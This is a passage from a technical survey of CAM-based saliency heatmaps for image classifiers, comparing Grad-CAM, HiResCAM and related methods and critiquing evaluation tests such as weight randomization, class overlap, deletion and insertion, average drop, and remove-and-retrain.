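Cai also gives a theoretical argument for HiResCAM that extends beyond networks with one fully connected layer. Cai treats the cells as players in a cooperative game whose payout is the class score. A player's Shapley value is the change in the payout when that player joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. If a linear formula approximates the score, each cell's Shapley value equals its HiResCAM value before ReLU. The approximation is exact for a single fully connected layer and may be poor for a deeper stack.

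Grad-CAM generally lacks this property, but Cai defends averaging the gradients on practical grounds, because gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while feature maps preserve the image's layout more dependably. Kim and colleagues found that blurring their unaveraged heatmaps by a certain amount made them look much like Grad-CAM's. They argue that averaging implicitly blurs the heatmap by an amount nobody chose, and that setting the blur deliberately would be better.

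Tests that mask parts of the picture don't clearly favour HiResCAM. Using all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, Cai kept the highlighted regions, darkened the rest and measured how much the probability of the predicted class dropped. A smaller drop is better. At the last convolution of ResNet-50, the average drop was 16.9% with Grad-CAM and 18.0% with HiResCAM. On VGG-16 it was 22.7% and 25.1%. Grad-CAM did slightly better on both networks, perhaps partly because its heatmaps were somewhat larger and left more of the picture visible. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of a network that detects prostate cancer in tissue slides, HiResCAM agreed well with occlusion maps, but CAM and Grad-CAM++ outperformed it when the researchers removed larger shares of the input.

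Even where all three methods agree, a bright region does not necessarily support the decision. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "cat" and "dog", and a region adds 2 to the cat score and 3 to the dog score. The heatmap for "cat" marks the region, although removing it would raise the probability of "cat". Cai proves that a Grad-CAM heatmap computed from the probability of "cat", instead of its score, is a weighted sum of differences between the heatmap for "cat" and those for the other classes, so evidence for another class counts against "cat". However, such a heatmap fades to almost nothing when the network is nearly certain. This happened with a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵.

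### A classifier cut off from part of the picture

If part of a picture cannot affect the score, any highlighting there is an error. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* uses this idea first in a proof and then in an experiment.

The proof concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. The researchers set the linear layer's weights for the bottom half of the feature maps to zero and draw all other weights at random. They prove that, with more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value over many random draws is positive in every cell whose image patch is not completely black. Their lower bound on this average rises with the brightness of the patch and also holds in the bottom half.

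The steps of Grad-CAM help explain this result. The averaged weights come entirely from the top half, and since they are random, they are negative as often as positive. The weighted sum in an active bottom cell is therefore positive about half the time. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

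The researchers modified VGG-16 so that the lowest 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not influence any class score. They removed the network's last pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. After training on ImageNet, the network had the right class among its first five guesses for 87.0% of the validation pictures, slightly below the 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

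The researchers then built two sets of 100 pictures, each covering the same 100 kinds of animal with one picture per kind. For the first set, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same kind of animal. The visible seam made these pictures unrealistic, so they generated the second set with the image generator DALL·E 3, prompting it for one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind. They cropped the results so that one animal lay mainly in the cut-off zone.

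Each heatmap's score is the strength of its highlighting in the cut-off zone as a percentage of its strength in the whole picture. Strength means the square root of the sum of the squared heatmap values, so the score is not the share of the highlighted area that lies in the zone. An evenly bright heatmap would score 49.1%.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
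| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Opti-CAM searches for the weights that give the highest class score when the heatmap masks the picture. Opti-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't average gradients, but all three still highlighted the cut-off zone. Like Grad-CAM, they give each feature map a single weight, so if the upper animal's fur makes a fur feature important, the lower animal's fur lights up as well. Eigen-CAM ignores the class score, so it is unsurprising that it did worst.

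HiResCAM's perfect result follows from the test's design, because zero weights produce zero gradients in the blocked cells and HiResCAM multiplies by those gradients. Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't apply to the rest of this heatmap, since the network has three fully connected layers.

An ordinary classifier has no such wall, so the percentages don't estimate how large the error usually is. They do show that the error can be substantial in a network with realistic accuracy. Grad-CAM passes randomization tests, which check whether a heatmap changes when the weights are scrambled, so those tests don't detect the error.

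Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) had already found the same error in a ResNet. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, they arranged four photographs in a grid and ran each one separately through the convolutional layers of VGG-19 or ResNet-152. They computed the class score from the top left photograph alone, but Grad-CAM also highlighted a second photograph of the same class at the bottom right.

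A standard ResNet-152 pools over the entire feature map, so its last layer avoids the averaging error. Here the pooling covered only a quarter of the grid, so the other cells had zero gradients, and averaging mixed these with the rest. LayerCAM avoided the error, as did multiplying activations by gradients cell by cell, which amounts to HiResCAM without the ReLU. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that typical networks don't contain such disconnected parts. They also found that heatmaps made without averaging were noisy at earlier layers of intact networks.

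### From cells to pixels

HiResCAM failed in a different way on the masked VGG network. Its heatmaps were always blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, even though only the lowest 24% was cut off and rows 89 to 170 could still affect the score.

The cause is that a cell can be influenced by pixels outside the area it covers in the heatmap. The full area that can influence it is called its receptive field. The lowest row of cells still connected to the output was the fifth of 14. It covers pixel rows 65 to 80, but its receptive field reaches down to row 170. A paw at row 150 could therefore raise the score through a cell in the fifth row, and the heatmap would highlight an area far above the paw. HiResCAM correctly identified which cells contributed. The error arose when the software enlarged the grid and laid it over the picture as if each cell depended only on the pixels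 beneath it.

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge. Kim and colleagues measured this for VGG-16 by averaging the gradients of its last feature maps with respect to the pixels over many pictures. The influence closely followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically. The cells of these maps are 16 pixels apart, so on this curve a cell's own square of 16 by 16 pixels accounts for only about 4% of the total influence.

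The spread can also vary within a network. *FAME* (2026) found that different cells in ResNet-101 drew on areas of different sizes, some of them large, for one ImageNet picture. The shallow face recognition network IResNet34 drew on fairly fixed local areas. The paper concludes that enlarged CAM-type heatmaps can mislead. Vision transformers have a similar problem because attention mixes information from distant patches, and Eshghi and colleagues list aligning tokens with pixels among the remaining difficulties for methods that use these models.

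Ordinary interpolation blends only neighbouring cells, so it doesn't reflect these wide areas of influence. Kim and colleagues instead spread each cell's value over the picture along the measured bell curve, and combined this with their unaveraged weights. When they masked each picture with its heatmap, the network's confidence fell by 21.9% on average, compared with 46.6% for Grad-CAM. But their heatmaps were wider and hid less of the picture. When both methods kept exactly half of the pixels, the drops were 39.9% and 47.9%, so the gap shrank by about two thirds. A wider blur also cannot show which pixels within a receptive field mattered in a particular picture.

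Researchers have found the same problem in prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing its parts with learned examples. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calculates the receptive field of each cell and uses it to draw the heatmap. It also proposes limiting the size of receptive fields so that they match recognisable parts of objects. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) changes the training so that the network processes each picture twice, the second time with a mask based on its own heatmap, and is penalised if the heatmap changes. Limiting receptive fields and adding this penalty both require training a new network, so neither can correct the heatmaps of a classifier already in use.

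## Whether the heatmap changes when the model or the class changes

A heatmap can explain a classifier only if it depends on what the classifier has learned. If replacing the learned weights with random numbers leaves the heatmap unchanged, the heatmap reflects the picture or the network's design, not the reasons for a decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two randomization tests on this idea, one that scrambles the weights and one that scrambles the training labels. Other researchers have since tested whether the heatmap changes when only the class does, because a heatmap for "boxer" should not look like a heatmap for "tiger cat".

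### Scrambling the weights or the labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues first make a heatmap with the trained network. They then replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers and make the heatmap again. They randomize the layer below as well and continue downward until no learned weights are left, a procedure they call cascading randomization. They also randomize one layer at a time while keeping all the others as trained, to see how much a heatmap depends on each layer.

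In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 7 might be labelled "2". They then trained new networks of the same design until each gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. These networks could memorise the labels but had no general rule to learn, and they did no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels. They argue that if heatmaps for CT scans stayed the same when a network was trained on random diagnoses, the heatmaps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

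The largest network in the main tests was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The researchers scrambled it in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a network with only fully connected layers. They trained both on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

To decide whether a heatmap had changed, they looked at it and also computed four measures of similarity:

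| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Signed rank correlation | The order of the pixels from the most negative value to the most positive |
| Absolute rank correlation | The order of the pixels by size of value, ignoring the sign |
| SSIM (structural similarity index) | The means, variances and covariance of small patches |
| HOG correlation | The directions of edges within blocks of 16 by 16 pixels |

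When the researchers compared random noise with gradient-based heatmaps for 50 ImageNet pictures, all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero. A value near zero therefore means that two heatmaps have little in common.

The two feature maps from the earlier example, A1 = [4, 0; 2, 0] and A2 = [0, 1; 0, 3], can illustrate this comparison. With weights of 0.3 and −0.1, Grad-CAM produced the heatmap [1.2, 0; 0.6, 0]. Scrambling only the layers above the feature maps changes the weights but not the maps. If the new weights are 0.2 and 0.1, the heatmap becomes [0.8, 0.1; 0.4, 0.3], and its rank correlation with the original is 0.95. If the new weights are −0.2 and 0.1, it becomes [0, 0.1; 0, 0.3], and the correlation is −0.89. Because the result depends so much on the random draw, a fair test needs many pictures and preferably several draws.

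### Which methods passed

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same picture however much of the network they randomized. In one example, the Guided Backpropagation pictures from a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays were virtually indistinguishable from those of a completely random network. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so it failed for the same reason.

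The label test gave similar results. Grad-CAM heatmaps broke up into disconnected areas when the network had learned shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed somewhat, but they still had positive values across most of a handwritten 0, so a viewer could easily mistake them for a sensible explanation.

Two other methods got mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one before multiplying. A bird remained visible in both kinds of heatmap after the researchers scrambled several blocks of Inception v3, and the absolute rank correlation stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Multiplying by the picture explains the discrepancy. A black pixel has a value of zero, so it gets a zero in the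 heatmap whatever its gradient is. The outline of a white digit on a black background therefore survives even if the gradients are random.

Grad-CAM did not pass by every measure either. On Inception v3, its SSIM values stayed high during the scrambling, close to those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The formula for SSIM suggests a possible reason. For a patch from heatmap A and the same patch from heatmap B, it is

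SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both patches are blank, every μ and σ is zero, both fractions equal one, and the patches count as identical. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which often leaves large blank areas, so two heatmaps can get a high SSIM from the places where neither marks anything.

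Other measures can mislead in a similar way. For example, the heatmaps [1.2, 1; 1, 1] and [1, 1; 1, 1.2] have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their brightest cells are in opposite corners. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a real case with the built-in heatmaps of a vision transformer. After the researchers scrambled all the model's weights, the cosine similarity was still 0.963, but the brightest 10% of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give.

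### Heatmaps and edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks abrupt changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, so it cannot explain a classification, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some heatmaps. In a photograph of a bird, the strongest edges often belong to the bird, so a heatmap that only marks edges will seem to confirm a viewer's expectation that the classifier uses the bird.

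Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show why a heatmap can behave like an edge detector. The network slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for a pixel is then the sum of the weights that multiplied it wherever the filter's result was positive. Across a plain sky, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, some results change sign and the gradient changes with them. This happens even if the filter's weights are random. They thought a similar principle might apply to deeper networks but did not prove it.

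An edge detector can also serve as a control. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, uses a filter that subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one, leaving small spots that stand out from their surroundings. If heatmaps do worse on some breasts than on others, and by a wider margin than the filter does, the image alone doesn't explain the gap. The study also uses networks with random weights as a control, to test whether the gap depends on anything the classifier learned.

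### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Guided Backpropagation may have failed because of the pictures used in the tests. An MNIST picture contains nothing but one digit, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a random network may also respond to it. Both heatmaps would then mark the digit, and both could be correct. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object.

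They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different features from those a random one responds to. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the pictures and trained a network to recognise the incomplete digits. On complete digits, its Guided Backpropagation pictures clearly differed from those of a random network. In the second task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Each network's heatmaps marked what it had learned to name.

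The third task paired a photograph from one group of five classes, such as espresso, with a photograph from another group, such as baboon. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. The researchers adapted an ImageNet network to this task, reaching about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation then marked only the espresso. With a random network, or with the ImageNet network before adaptation, it marked both photographs.

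Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder, because it influences both the network and the pictures people test it on. Their corrected test compares trained and random networks on several tasks instead of only the usual one. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, the only methods they tested, both pass. Their results therefore don't directly concern Grad-CAM, and they relied on example images rather than similarity scores.

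Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes from Yona and Greenfeld's work that a failed test doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to weights in general. The failure still matters where it occurred, because someone with an ordinary digit classifier and a Guided Backpropagation picture cannot tell from the picture whether the classifier has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also acknowledge that if a method can pass their corrected test by responding to the model on some specially designed task, the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

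### Noise and what scrambling leaves behind

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test and occlusion tests ranked methods very differently on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In the weight test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. But when the researchers blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each picture, the classifier's confidence fell substantially more with Guided Backpropagation's scores than with those of the other three methods.

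Binder and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to noise. In the SSIM formula, the covariance σ_AB averages zero when two heatmaps are unrelated. A method that ignored the classifier and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get one of the best possible scores. They prove a similar result for rank correlation and mean squared difference. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so a plain gradient heatmap may change after scrambling partly because it contains noise, rather than because it follows the model closely.

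Noise is a less likely explanation for Grad-CAM's result because its heatmaps are smooth. But the second part of Binder and colleagues' argument, about what top-down scrambling leaves in place, does apply to Grad-CAM. Scrambling the top layers doesn't affect the layers below. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the scrambled layers above them can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues scrambled all layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth and made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. The heatmaps still marked the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, but not the lake or the grass.

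Strong features also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit adds up two equally large groups of inputs with random weights, and every input in one group is at least K times as strong as any in the other. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

1/2 − arctan(K)/π

which is about 3% for K = 10. A scrambled network may thus give completely different answers and still draw mostly on the same parts of the picture.

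Some networks hardly change when researchers scramble a single layer. In a ResNet, a skip connection adds a copy of a block's input to the block's output, so the input can bypass a scrambled layer inside the block. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer near the end of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. A faithful heatmap should then stay much the same, but a less accurate method whose heatmap changed more would do better on the test.

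Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when scrambling changes what the model does, but they object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change. In their view, the test can only show whether scrambling had an effect.

Occlusion creates unnatural pictures, so better results under it are not conclusive evidence in favour of Guided Backpropagation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) gives an example using VGG-16. On one pixel-removal measure where higher is better, Guided Backpropagation scored 2.30 at its best layer, but a random heatmap scored 1.59, higher than Grad-CAM++ at 1.25.

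### CAM methods after scrambling

Neither Binder and colleagues nor Yona and Greenfeld tested Grad-CAM or its variants. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did so in November 2026, using a network that recognises brain tumours on MRI scans. They scrambled the network from the top down and computed rank correlations between the heatmaps from before and after for 60 scans, averaged over five random draws.

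| Method | Classifier layer only | Down to a middle block | Down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

Eigen-CAM's value is 1.000 because it ignores the class score. LayerCAM uses gradients but discards the negative ones. A scrambled classifier layer produces roughly as many positive gradients as negative ones, so LayerCAM adds up the feature maps with random positive weights. Over hundreds of maps, the randomness largely averages out, and the heatmap approaches a picture of overall activity. The trained network's heatmap probably resembled that picture too. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients. HiResCAM keeps them, so random contributions can cancel, and its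 heatmaps changed much more than LayerCAM's.

LayerCAM had the best hit rate on tumours of the existing methods in the study, at 30.7% compared with Grad-CAM's 19.9%. Since its heatmaps hardly changed when the network lost its ability to classify, its hits are weak evidence that the classifier used the tumours.

Grad-CAM's 0.330 is low. Even unrelated heatmaps would average somewhat above zero, because the researchers took absolute values, which count a reversed pattern as similar. Further down the network, the values varied more between random draws than between most of the gradient-based methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore don't rank those methods by this test and use it only to identify Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM as largely independent of the classifier.

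*FedXCrop* (2026) found a similar result in a network that detects crop diseases. Grad-CAM's correlation across 40 pictures was 0.39 after the researchers scrambled the classifier layer and 0.18 after they scrambled the whole network. For SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of a picture, the correlation was 0.75 after the first step and 0.81 after the second, and fell to 0.32 only when they scrambled further blocks. Adebayo and colleagues had found that SmoothGrad changed substantially in their label test, so a method can do well in one test and poorly in another.

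Grad-CAM's good results on the two tests don't prove that its heatmaps are faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, and the objections to them imply that passing is necessary only if the scrambling really changed what the network responds to. Random noise also passes, and Grad-CAM highlighted the part of the picture that the masked VGG network could not use.

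Researchers can also design a method with the tests in mind. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the method that multiplies gradients by pixel values so that the heatmap goes almost blank when any layer of VGG-19 is randomized. This removes the misleading outline of the bird, but it doesn't show that the trained network's heatmap marks the right pixels. Researchers have also altered models to produce misleading heatmaps while keeping their accuracy.

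### Heatmaps for different classes

A heatmap can depend on the learned weights and still look the same for every class. It might then show which parts of the image the network responded to, but not why it predicted one label rather than another. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether heatmaps differ between classes by making one for each of the network's top two predicted classes for each picture. They then measured the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each heatmap. Two sets of that size chosen independently at random would overlap by about 5%.

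They sampled 1,000 pictures for each network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%, a lenient limit. The table gives the p-values for ImageNet. A value below 0.05 is a pass, and a value close to 1 means the overlaps tended to be above 50%.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalization |
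|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, and only at the last convolution, one of the two layers tested. Williamson and colleagues attribute the pass to that layer having fewer than 20 active feature maps for a typical class, with different maps active for different classes. But in the standard DenseNet-201, this convolution produces 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the final pooling step, so a heatmap from it leaves out most of the evidence behind the score. Grad-CAM failed at the normalization layer, which covers all 1,920 maps.

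The heatmaps for a network's first and second choices can overlap without either being wrong. The second choice is often a similar class, such as another breed of dog, and the network may use the same head and fur for both. In networks like ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM heatmaps of the last feature maps show how much each cell added to the score, overlap means that the same cells contributed to both scores. Both heatmaps can then be accurate but not help explain why the network predicted "terrier" rather than "poodle".

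CASE, the method that the paper proposes, tries to answer that question by removing what similar classes share. It takes the gradient for the chosen class, averages the gradients for the three classes that the network most often confuses with it, and subtracts the part of the first gradient that points in the same direction as the average:

g′ = g − (g · m / |m|²) m

Here g is the gradient for the chosen class, m is the average gradient for the confused classes, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In the earlier seabird example, the weights were 0.3 and −0.1 for the auklet and 0.3 and −0.3 for the cormorant. If the cormorant is the only confused class, the fraction is 0.12/0.18 = 2/3, and the new weights are 0.1 and 0.1. CASE thus keeps a third of the auklet's weight for A1. Finer-CAM removed that weight completely because A1 supports both birds equally.

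CASE passed on all four networks, as expected, since it is designed to remove shared evidence. Passing the test doesn't show that the remaining evidence decided between the classes, because random heatmaps would also overlap very little. Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much the network's confidence fell. On ResNet-50, it fell by 14.1 percentage points with CASE and 13.6 with Grad-CAM, and the two methods didn't differ significantly on any of the four networks.

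## Tests that remove pixels or plant a known shortcut

A heatmap for "cat" is meant to mark the regions that raised the cat score, so the score should fall when those regions are removed. Removing the brightest 5% of pixels, as in the comparison of CASE and Grad-CAM, tests this at only one arbitrary cut-off. Other tests remove pixels step by step, or train a new network on the damaged pictures. Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data, so they know in advance what the heatmaps should mark.

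### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion scores in 2018. To compute a deletion score, a program replaces pixels in order from the brightest in the heatmap to the darkest, using a constant colour or a blurred copy of the picture, and runs the classifier after each step. The score is the area under the curve of the class probability against the share of pixels removed. A low score is good because it means the probability fell early.

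Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the intact picture, 0.4 with half of the pixels removed and 0.1 with all of them removed. If straight lines join these points, the area is

0.5 × (0.9 + 0.4)/2 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.325 + 0.125 = 0.45

With a second heatmap, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and the area is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. The first heatmap ranks higher because removing its brighter half lowered the classifier's probability more. Real tests use many more steps.

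The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap first. Here a high score is good, because a few restored pixels were enough for the classifier to recognise the class.

A heatmap can do well on the insertion score and badly on the deletion score when the region it ranks highest is sufficient for the classifier's answer but not necessary. For example, a photograph might have a dog in each half, with either dog enough for the answer "dog", and the heatmap might rank the whole left half above the right. Deleting the left half leaves the probability of "dog" at 0.9, and the deletion score is a poor 0.70. Restoring only the left half raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the insertion score is a good 0.70.

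When they remove pixels, most researchers track the class probability, but Grad-CAM usually explains the class score before softmax. A heatmap can therefore correctly mark a region that raises all class scores equally, even though removing that region leaves the probability unchanged.

Both measures use only the ranking of the pixels, so rescaling a heatmap doesn't affect them. But the pixels in the blank areas of a Grad-CAM heatmap all have the same value, so the software has to rank them arbitrarily.

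### Average drop

The paper that introduced Grad-CAM++ also introduced average drop. The picture is multiplied by its heatmap, so that bright regions stay visible and dark ones turn black. If p is the class probability for the intact picture and p′ the probability for the masked one, the drop is

max(0, p − p′)/p

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 25%. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as a drop of zero, so the average drop for these two pictures is 12.5%. A lower average drop is better. Researchers often also report the share of pictures whose probability rises, which is 50% here.

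Average drop depends heavily on the size of the highlighted area. A heatmap at full brightness everywhere would leave each picture unchanged and get a perfect 0% while explaining nothing. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues omit the measure from their comparison because of a flaw other researchers identified in 2024.

### Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in 2026

Three papers from 2026 compare Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on different kinds of pictures. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah) uses 200 photographs of hand signs and a small network with about 300,000 weights. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah) uses a similar network and 200 photographs of healthy and diseased vegetable crops. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compute deletion and insertion scores for 180 brain scans and 180 everyday photographs, and measure localization on larger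 sets.

| Pictures | Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | Deletion | lower | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Hand signs | Insertion | higher | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Hand signs | Average drop | lower | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Crop diseases | Average drop | lower | 41.5% | 61.6% |
| Brain scans | Deletion | lower | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Brain scans | Insertion | higher | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Brain scans | Hit rate | higher | 19.9% | 23.6% |
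| Brain scans | Overlap with tumour | higher | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Everyday photographs | Deletion | lower | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Everyday photographs | Insertion | higher | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Everyday photographs | Hit rate | higher | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| Everyday photographs | Overlap with object | higher | 37.8% | 42.8% |

Overlap is the area that the annotation shares with the brighter part of the heatmap, divided by the area that either of them covers.

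Grad-CAM outperformed Grad-CAM++ on every measure in the table that involves altering the image, though only slightly on everyday photographs. Grad-CAM++ was better at locating tumours, so choosing a method for brain scans by hit rate would mean choosing the one with worse deletion and insertion scores.

The localization ranking also changes with the type of tumour. For gliomas, Grad-CAM++ typically put 1.85 times as much of its brightness inside the tumour as a uniform heatmap would, compared with 1.30 times for Grad-CAM. For pituitary tumours, which are much smaller, the figures were 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.84 for Grad-CAM. Rankings can also depend on which average is used. HiResCAM had the lowest mean deletion score on brain scans, but Grad-CAM had the lowest median.

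On hand signs, the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps marked little more than the fingers, while the Grad-CAM heatmaps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network used context that Grad-CAM++ left out. The size of the highlighted area alone could explain part of the difference in average drop. But Grad-CAM also did better on deletion and insertion, which depend only on how the heatmaps rank the pixels.

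Deleting or inserting pixels in random order gives a baseline. On hand signs, the random order scored 0.21 for deletion and 0.61 for insertion, clearly worse than either method. On crop diseases, it scored 0.225 for deletion, better than the two methods' 0.356 and 0.340. Both methods beat it on insertion, but only slightly, scoring 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902.

Mandal and colleagues explain the deletion result by noting that a leaf fills most of the picture, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of diseased tissue elsewhere. They consider insertion and average drop more informative for such pictures. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no independent evidence of which pixels the network used, so the deletion result could also mean that the heatmaps ranked the pixels poorly.

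Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a related conflict on brain scans. Their method, which combines two layers, had the best mean insertion score but a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM. They attribute the worse deletion score to the method's finely structured heatmaps, because removing scattered pixels damages the scan less than removing one solid area. For the leaves, scattered removal seems to have done more damage than compact removal. A deletion score therefore depends partly on the shape of the removed area and how robust the network is to its removal.

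### Retraining on damaged pictures

Pictures with holes or blurred patches look unlike anything in the training data. The probability of "cat" may fall because the removed or blurred pixels were evidence for a cat, or because the classifier responds erratically to unfamiliar pictures. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues consider this problem worse for brain scans than for everyday photographs, because fine texture matters for the diagnosis, and they give deletion less weight than insertion and localization.

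Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addresses the problem by training a new network on damaged pictures. The researchers make a heatmap for every training and test picture and replace the highest-scoring pixels, a fixed share of each picture, with a constant value. They train the new network on the damaged training pictures and measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures. If accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, the heatmaps marked pixels with information about the label. Unfamiliarity with the damage cannot explain the fall, because the new network saw similar damage throughout its training.

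A drawback of ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies entirely on a metal token in the corner of the X-ray, and its heatmaps correctly mark the token. Once ROAR removes the tokens, a new network can learn to recognise pneumonia from the lungs instead. Its accuracy may stay high, and ROAR would then score the heatmaps poorly even though they were faithful to the original classifier.

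The holes can also reveal the label. If a heatmap covers a bird exactly, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise the outline. ROAR also requires training a new network for each method and each share of pixels removed, and the resulting accuracy describes a whole set of heatmaps, not the one a user is looking at.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe a similar trade-off in a method that uses a second network to make heatmaps. They trained this network with either one fixed classifier or a changing pool of classifiers that kept learning from masked images. In their best settings, the pool lowered the error in locating objects from 35.7% to 33.2%. But they warn that such heatmaps are meant to show every region that some classifier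 might use, and may be unsuitable for explaining a particular one.

### The doctor and nurse classifier

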